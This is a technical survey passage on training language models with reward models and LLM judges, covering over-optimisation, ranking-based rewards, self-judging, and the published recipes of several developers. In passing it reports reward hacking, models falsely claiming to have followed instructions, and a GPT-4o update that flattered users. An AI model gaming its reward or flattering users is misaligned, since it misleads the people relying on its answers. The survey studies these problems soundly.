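Liang and colleagues trained a judge without any human labels. The judge gives eight verdicts on each pair, each recorded as −1 or +1. The program averages these, adds the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the total as the new label. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is +0.5, the total is +0.3 and the label stays positive. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus for critiques that resemble the others.

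The method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels. It can reduce random errors, but it cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes every time, because the verdicts still agree.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

All of these accuracy figures come from fixed sets of answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether judges that are more accurate on such sets also train better policies. It used creative writing, where no program can check the answers.

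Their data came from LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counts as the better one. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to predict the winner and called it Gold. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Like the gold model of Gao and colleagues, it then stood in for people. It relabelled about 21,800 pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 judges of two kinds:

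- **Answer-only judges** wrote "A" or "B" immediately and learned by next-token prediction.
- **Thinking judges** reasoned first and learned by GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict.

Each judge then supplied the preferences for training policies with online DPO. It compared two new stories per prompt in both orders, and pairs with conflicting verdicts were dropped. Gold compared stories from different stages of all the training runs, and a Bradley–Terry model converted its choices into Elo ratings.

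Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than answer-only judges of every size. GRPO raised the accuracy of the thinking judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. But the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
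| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero. But the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons, and each setting had one training run per judge, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

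Policies trained by thinking judges also deteriorated more, losing an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run, the thinking judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 steps, while Gold's rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales aren't comparable, but the opposite trends are the usual sign of over-optimisation.

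More training could make a judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. One thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Among thinking judges, however, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

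Raychev and colleagues point out that accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not how its errors affect training. Two equally accurate judges can push a policy in different directions, because some pairs change the policy more than others. The policy also writes new kinds of stories as it learns, and a judge's accuracy on old stories may not carry over to them.

They also suggest that thinking judges may learn reasoning that leads to the right verdict on familiar stories but is unreliable on new ones, because GRPO rewarded only the verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured a related problem by comparing judges' critiques with human ones. They found flawed critiques behind 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those from a judge with 7 billion parameters. This rarely happened in mathematics,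 where a guess seldom produces the right answer. When the researchers also rewarded critiques whose main points matched a person's, the judges' verdicts became more accurate.

The experiment does not show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, and Gold may have favoured the answer-only judges because it was also an answer-only model. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. No people judged the stories. In one setting, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line, which people would probably dislike if they read several of them.

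Other evidence does support a gap between accuracy and usefulness, though. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. A small judge that was 83% accurate at comparing such answers with the correct ones lowered the model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. A much stronger judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, raised it to 31.8.

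Aggarwal and colleagues also found that a judge improves a policy more when it has been trained on that policy's own answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with 32-billion-parameter judges that differed only in how they had been trained. With a judge trained on its own answers, the policy scored 43.4% on competition mathematics. Judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on those answers, but the policy scored 41.1% and 40.4% with them, slightly less than the 41.9% it reached with a judge that had no special training.

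### Scores or rankings

Online DPO needs only a winner and a loser, but PPO and GRPO need a numerical reward for every answer. One solution is to have the judge compare each sampled answer with a reference answer, and to use the probability it gives to "A", the verdict that the sampled answer is better, as the reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards much of the judge's information about quality. A judge that has reasoned to a conclusion tends to give "A" a probability near 0 or 1, whether the difference in quality is large or small.

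Suppose four answers get probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. GRPO would then treat the first three as equally good, even if the judge could rank them. RRC, short for Ranking-based Reward Construction, instead has the judge compare answers with each other and counts their wins:

$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if $y_i$ wins the comparison and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. With $\alpha = 1$ and a consistent ranking, the four answers get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so GRPO now assigns each answer a different advantage.

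If the judge's verdicts are circular, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all three answers earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Wang and colleagues ask the judge about each pair several times, then overrule the least-supported verdicts until they have a consistent order to train the policy on.

The second version of RRC counts each answer's wins against a fixed set of "anchor" answers from the reference model. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 verdicts, while comparing each answer with four anchors takes 64. Eight anchors would take 128, so anchors reduce the number of verdicts only when the group of answers is more than about twice as large as the set of anchors.

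Wang and colleagues tested these rewards by using GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which had a win rate of 27.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 before training.

| Source of the reward | Judge with 3 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Probability of "A", after reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Probability of "A", without reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
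| Wins against the other samples | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 37.5% | 41.3% |

DPO on the same preference data reached 29.8%. The generative judges also learned from people's written explanations of their choices, so the comparison with the standard reward model isn't entirely fair. But the second, fourth and fifth rows use the same kind of judge, so the gain of 3 to 5 points comes from how the researchers turned its verdicts into rewards.

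Part of that gain may come from using the judge more often. A probability reward uses one comparison per answer, while ranking eight samples against each other uses seven. More votes and more anchors both improved results further, but performance levelled off or fell slightly with 256 anchors. Aggarwal and colleagues saw a similar effect on AlpacaEval 2, where their policy's length-adjusted win rate was 40.1% when the judge scored each answer alone and 43.9% when it compared all the pairs.

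Counting wins also loses information about how much better one answer is than another, which Wang and colleagues want a reward to reflect. Four answers in a strict order always earn 3, 2, 1 and 0, even if they are nearly identical. Comparing answers with anchors reduces this problem, because four similar answers will usually beat a similar number of anchors.

### One model in both roles

A policy that can write a verdict can judge its own answers. Developers of large systems such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 also use language models as judges.

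Training one network to both judge and write solutions can improve its performance at both tasks. In *Generative Verifiers*, adding correct solutions to a judge's training data made its verdicts more accurate on every task, although adding too many made them less accurate. Learning to check solutions also made the model better at writing them. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that training a policy on examples of judging didn't change the quality of its answers.

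Having the policy judge its own answers also takes less compute, because no separate judge has to be trained. Aggarwal and colleagues used 128 high-end GPUs to train each of their 32-billion-parameter judges, twice as many as they used for the policy. The table gives the policy's average accuracy in competition mathematics after training with different judges, none of which saw the correct answers.

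| Judge | Accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Best of three standard reward models, 7 billion parameters | 36.1% |
| The same 1.7-billion-parameter model | 38.8% |
| The same model, after training as a judge | 37.8% |
| Separate model, 32 billion parameters | 41.9% |
| Separate model, 32 billion parameters, after training as a judge | 43.4% |

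The policy improved more from its own verdicts than from those of a much larger standard reward model. One likely reason is that the judging copy reasoned at length, while the policy answered directly during training. But the separate 32-billion-parameter judge helped almost twice as much as the policy's own verdicts. The data processing inequality applies only to what a reward model gets from the comparisons, so it doesn't limit the value of a larger pretrained judge, which brings knowledge that the policy lacks.

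The fourth row suggests that the model and its judge missed the same kinds of errors. Training the models to judge their own answers made the large one about 10 points more accurate as a judge but hardly changed the small one's accuracy.

Self-judging works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. An integral, for example, can be hard to find, but differentiating the result is a routine check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds and Lopez, 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved by 8% on integration problems by writing its own practice questions, solving them and judging its solutions.

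Social judgements cannot be checked this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about people's feelings, intentions and preferences. The model's scores rose by 2 to 2.5 points on three benchmarks but fell by 2.7 on UR-FUNNY, which tests humour recognition.

Their own method, RLCE, improved the same model much more. It has a frozen copy of the starting policy list observable evidence that would favour one answer over another and then check for each item, rather than judge directly which answer is right. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, the copy might check whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The model gained 6.4 points on UR-FUNNY and 3 to 31 points on the other benchmarks. Some of the errors in self-judging therefore came from how the model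 was questioned, not from a lack of knowledge.

A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own, though these experiments give only indirect evidence of this. In self-rewarding training the policy writes both answers, so the bias could favour whichever is more typical of the model and strengthen its habits. The answers from Yuan and colleagues' model grew longer, which fits this explanation, but many judges, including people, favour longer answers anyway. Using a separate judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models as policies, judges and Gold, and warn that preferences common to that family may have affected their rankings.

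Using one network as both policy and judge also removes the fixed standard. Raychev and colleagues could see the ratings from a policy's judge and from Gold diverge because neither changed during training. When the judge changes along with the policy, a rising score may mean better answers or a more lenient judge. A changing judge can also make training unstable. In self-distillation experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, training broke down when the self-teacher always used the policy's latest parameters.

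Freezing a copy of the policy, as in RLCE, restores the fixed standard without having to train a judge, though the copy takes up memory. Yuan and colleagues let the judge change, but only between rounds. To decide when to stop training, they also had an outside judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, compare the policy's latest answers with its earlier ones every 200 steps.

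## What published training recipes kept and dropped (2023 to 2026)

Developers who publish their training methods have used nearly every approach described so far, often several in the same model. Most of their reports describe one finished recipe. A good model is evidence that the whole recipe worked, but to find out whether a particular part was necessary, developers must also train the model without it. Few run this experiment, called an ablation, at full scale.

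### Two recipes from 2023

According to its July 2023 report, Meta trained Llama 2 using RLHF with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in batches, using recent versions of the policy to write the answers. It used only rejection sampling for the first four versions and added PPO in the fifth. Much of the training therefore used the ordinary next-token loss, but every stage after the first fine-tuning depended on the reward models. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter version to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and rated the two equal on about 31%.

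Hugging Face used DPO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from October 2023, on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers from several language models. For each prompt, it paired the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one. The recipe used no reward model, no human comparisons and no answers sampled from Zephyr itself.

In an ablation, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on only the best answers lowered the score to 6.19, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 7.00. GPT-4 still acted as a separate judge, but it judged all the preference data before training began.

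### DPO with a reward model

Meta's Llama 3, from July 2024, used DPO but kept a reward model. Meta repeated roughly the following steps for six rounds:

1. Annotators compared answers from recent models and could edit the better one. An edited answer ranked above the chosen answer, which ranked above the rejected one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on these rankings.
3. The best policy so far wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one.
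4. Meta fine-tuned a model on the selected answers, along with other examples.
5. DPO trained the result on human comparisons, mostly from the latest batches.

Human comparisons therefore trained the policy both through the reward model, which selected example answers for next-token training, and directly through DPO. DPO's data was also much closer to on-policy than Zephyr's, because the latest comparisons included answers from the previous round's best models.

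Meta added a next-token term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues had done, and gave it a weight of 0.2. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. The marker that ends an answer, for example, appears in both the chosen and the rejected text, so DPO pushes its probability both up and down. Meta suspected that this conflict caused models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

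The report says Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. It gives no figures for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how well Meta tuned PPO or how large the difference was.

### Rewards from automatic checks

A program can often check an answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or run code against tests. The reward is then simply

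$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer passes the check}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no comparisons, but the policy must write its own answers. If 4 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group gives no useful signal. A problem that the policy solves once in 100 attempts gives a useful signal in only about 15% of groups of 16. The Chinese company Moonshot AI therefore chose problems of moderate difficulty for its large open model Kimi K2, according to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

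The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024. Its training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and RLVR, which used PPO with automatic checks for mathematics and precise instructions. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from about 60 to 64, and RLVR added less than a point. Ai2 also trained a reward model, but used it only to initialise PPO's value network. Adding the reward model's scores to the automatic rewards made the results worse.

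Ai2 kept the same three stages for OLMo 3, released in November 2025, but changed the pairs. Lambert, who worked on both models, describes a method called Delta Learning, which takes the chosen answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. Nobody has to compare individual answers, because the larger model's are usually better. Ai2 found that further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone made OLMo 3 worse, whereas DPO on the pairs improved it. Zephyr had also improved by learning from pairs after imitation stopped helping.

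Other developers still use DPO as one stage of several. SmolLM 3 was trained with DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a form of DPO on partly fresh data before a final round of RLVR. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a related loss, on data scored by a generative reward model. But Lambert considers DPO a way to make a good model rather than the best one. He thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to get higher peak performance from other methods. He offers this informed opinion as a hypothesis.

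Automatic checks let developers expand reinforcement learning without collecting more preferences. Moonshot built a system that could run over 10,000 isolated programming environments at once. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open model, describes building more than 10,000 checkable environments for software engineering, command-line tasks and difficult searches. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which every prompt has a programmatic check, partly to avoid training a reward model whose errors could dominate the updates.

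Training recipes that use automated checks depend less on human comparisons, but not necessarily on fewer neural networks, because some checks involve a network themselves. Moonshot used code to verify requirements such as length, but a language model to judge subtler instructions. It added another check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed the instructions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a different developer's model family, describes training a reasoning expert with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as a judge. For the tool-use expert, a judge inspected the files the expert had produced and gave graded scores.

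### Tasks that still need preferences

Creative writing, open-ended advice and tone have no single correct answer. *GLM-5* lists three aims for general training in areas like these: avoiding errors, responding with empathy and natural language, and doing well at particular tasks such as translation or role-play. A program can check for some errors, but it can't check whether a reply is insightful.

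Many developers now assess responses with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judge can check one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that training combines these assessments into one numerical reward, so it depends heavily on the quality of the judge. A few written criteria can also replace many individual comparisons, but people still have to decide what to reward.

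Comparisons can make rubric-based rewards more precise. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare a policy's answers in pairs and changed the criteria during training so that the policy could not learn to exploit a fixed standard. The method used no new human annotations. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the trained model improved on the original by 14.6% and outperformed models trained with the other methods they tried, including rubrics written for each prompt. These results suggest that pairwise judgement is still useful when the judge is a model and the criteria are explicit.

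### Models that judge their own answers

In reinforcement learning on tasks with no automatic check, Kimi K2 generates several answers to a prompt and then, as the critic, compares them in pairs. It uses three kinds of rubric: general values for the assistant, rules against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring), and criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request. Moonshot trained K2 to judge answers during supervised fine-tuning, using a mix of public and in-house preference data.

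The resulting rewards enter the same loss as the automatic ones. Let $\hat A_i$ be an answer's reward minus the average for all the answers to its prompt, and let $\rho_i$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Training minimises the average over these answers of

$$\big(\hat A_i-\tau\log\rho_i\big)^2$$

where $\tau$ limits how far the policy moves. If two answers earn 1 and 0 and $\tau=1$, the loss is zero when the first becomes 1.65 times as probable and the second 0.61 times. The method needs no value network. Moonshot also added a next-token loss on hand-picked examples to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned, much as InstructGPT had used pretraining text.

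A critic that changes with the policy could become more lenient, so Moonshot keeps updating it on K2's answers to tasks with automatic checks. Moonshot hopes that learning to recognise correct mathematics or working code will also improve the critic's judgement of subjective answers. This transfer is uncertain, because in tests by Razin and colleagues, reward models trained only on mathematics were close to chance on general chat and code. K2's critic also learned from general preferences, which may help, but *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives no separate measurement of the transfer where it describes the method.

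For K2, Moonshot still trained a separate model to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the conversation or documents, and used it as a reward model for faithfulness.

The developers dropped standard (scalar) reward models for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026, Section 5.1.1). Rules and tests still score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers prepared training data with rubrics and used the policy itself as a generative reward model, so reinforcement learning trains the same network to write answers and to judge them.

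The developers say the judge can use the model's own reasoning and therefore needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. They call the resulting performance superior, but in this section they give no figures, name no alternative they tested, and don't specify what reward trains the judging. DeepSeek-V4's training recipe drops the separate scalar network but keeps human annotations, a judge and the policy's own samples. The report's introduction still uses "reward models" for the scoring that guides each specialist.

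GLM-5's developers kept all the main kinds of reward and gave a reason for each:

| Source of reward | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Only cover what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward models | Consistent scores and efficient training | Easier for the policy to exploit |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

They also trained the policy on answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written text tended to produce wordy and formulaic answers. The GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 reports, published in the same year, differ on whether conventional reward models are still worth training, and neither includes an experiment that would settle the question.

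### Merging specialists by distillation

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into the final model, rather than training that model directly on all the rewards. Distillation replaced a stage in the previous version's training that had applied reinforcement learning to many tasks together.

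On-policy distillation works much like the self-distillation of Hübotter and colleagues, except that the teachers are the specialists and the student is a separate model. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards a teacher's. With $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ and weights $w_i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

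The aim is for the student to learn from the relevant specialist in each context, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem.

Suppose there are three possible next tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the teacher gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.40. A cheaper method looks only at the token that the student happened to write and uses this advantage:

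$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_E(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The advantage is −1.10 for the first token, 0.85 for the second and 0 for the third, so the update depends on which token the student drew. DeepSeek's developers found that this randomness often made training unstable, so they instead compared the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 of them. Storing these probabilities for every position and teacher would take too much space, so they stored each teacher's final internal states and recalculated the probabilities when needed.

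GLM-5 used on-policy distillation to recover skills that had weakened as the model was trained on one goal after another. In a final round of training, its developers used models saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers. Each prompt needed only one answer, because the advantage was calculated from the teacher instead of from a comparison within a group of answers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage" and contrasts this use with Qwen3, where large models taught smaller ones.

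With distillation, preferences enter the recipe when the specialist models are trained. A specialist may learn from human comparisons, a rubric or a test, but the final student is trained only on the specialist's token probabilities. The student can therefore pick up mistakes that a specialist learned from a faulty judge, even though the last stage uses no reward model.

Several of the newest open models use a similar design. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including ones for coding and office work, that teach a single model. According to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's notes on Moonshot's July 2026 report, K3's developers trained nine experts for different combinations of domain and reasoning effort, then merged them by distillation. Moonshot's own abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. Moonshot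 had released the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late November, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) merges several fine-tuned models into a student, then distils the specialists into it, using the full vocabulary as DeepSeek did.

### The recipes and their evidence

The table compares the main systems. "Own samples" covers the policy's training after its first supervised fine-tuning.

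| System | Date | How it used comparisons | Separate reward model? | Own samples? | What the report measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Human comparisons trained the reward models | Yes, two | Yes | Successive versions, and human comparisons with other models |
| Zephyr | October 2023 | DPO on pairs built from GPT-4's scores | No | No | Chat benchmarks with and without DPO |
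| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Reward model to select samples, and DPO | Yes | Yes, in rounds | Benchmarks and human comparisons of finished models |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o | Yes, to start the value network | Some in DPO, all in RLVR | Benchmarks after each stage, and ablations |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | The model ranked its own answers in pairs | Only for faithfulness | Yes | Benchmarks of the finished model |
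| OLMo 3 | November 2025 | DPO on answers from a strong and a weak model | No | Only in RLVR | Benchmarks after each stage, and ablations |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Part of a mixture of rewards | Yes | Yes | Benchmarks of the finished model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Human annotations and rubrics for self-judging | No scalar one | Yes | Benchmarks of the finished model |

Published recipes are moving away from training one general reward model on human comparisons, but the table can't show that this made the models better, because base models, data and computing budgets also changed. For example, DeepSeek-V4's pretraining used more than 32 trillion tokens, so its high benchmark scores are weak evidence for the value of letting the policy judge itself.

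The ablations in Zephyr and OLMo 3 support only the choice to learn from pairs instead of imitating the better answers. Those in Tülu 3 support leaving out a reward model's scores when a reliable check is available, but that doesn't mean the scores can be left out for creative writing. Testing DeepSeek's choice would require training the same specialist twice on the same prompts and human annotations, once with a scalar reward model and once with the policy as judge, and then having people compare the two specialists' new answers.

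### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The leading proprietary models are missing from the table because their developers publish much less about training. OpenAI gave some detail in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It said it fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It did not explain how it computed that signal.

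Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, also from May 2025, lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and mentions both verifiable rewards and generative reward models. These descriptions confirm that preferences or model judgements were still used in training, but they omit the amount of preference data, the exact losses and any ablation of the judge. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the descriptions don't establish whether the current ones learn from a scalar reward model, a generative judge, a direct loss such as DPO, or some combination.
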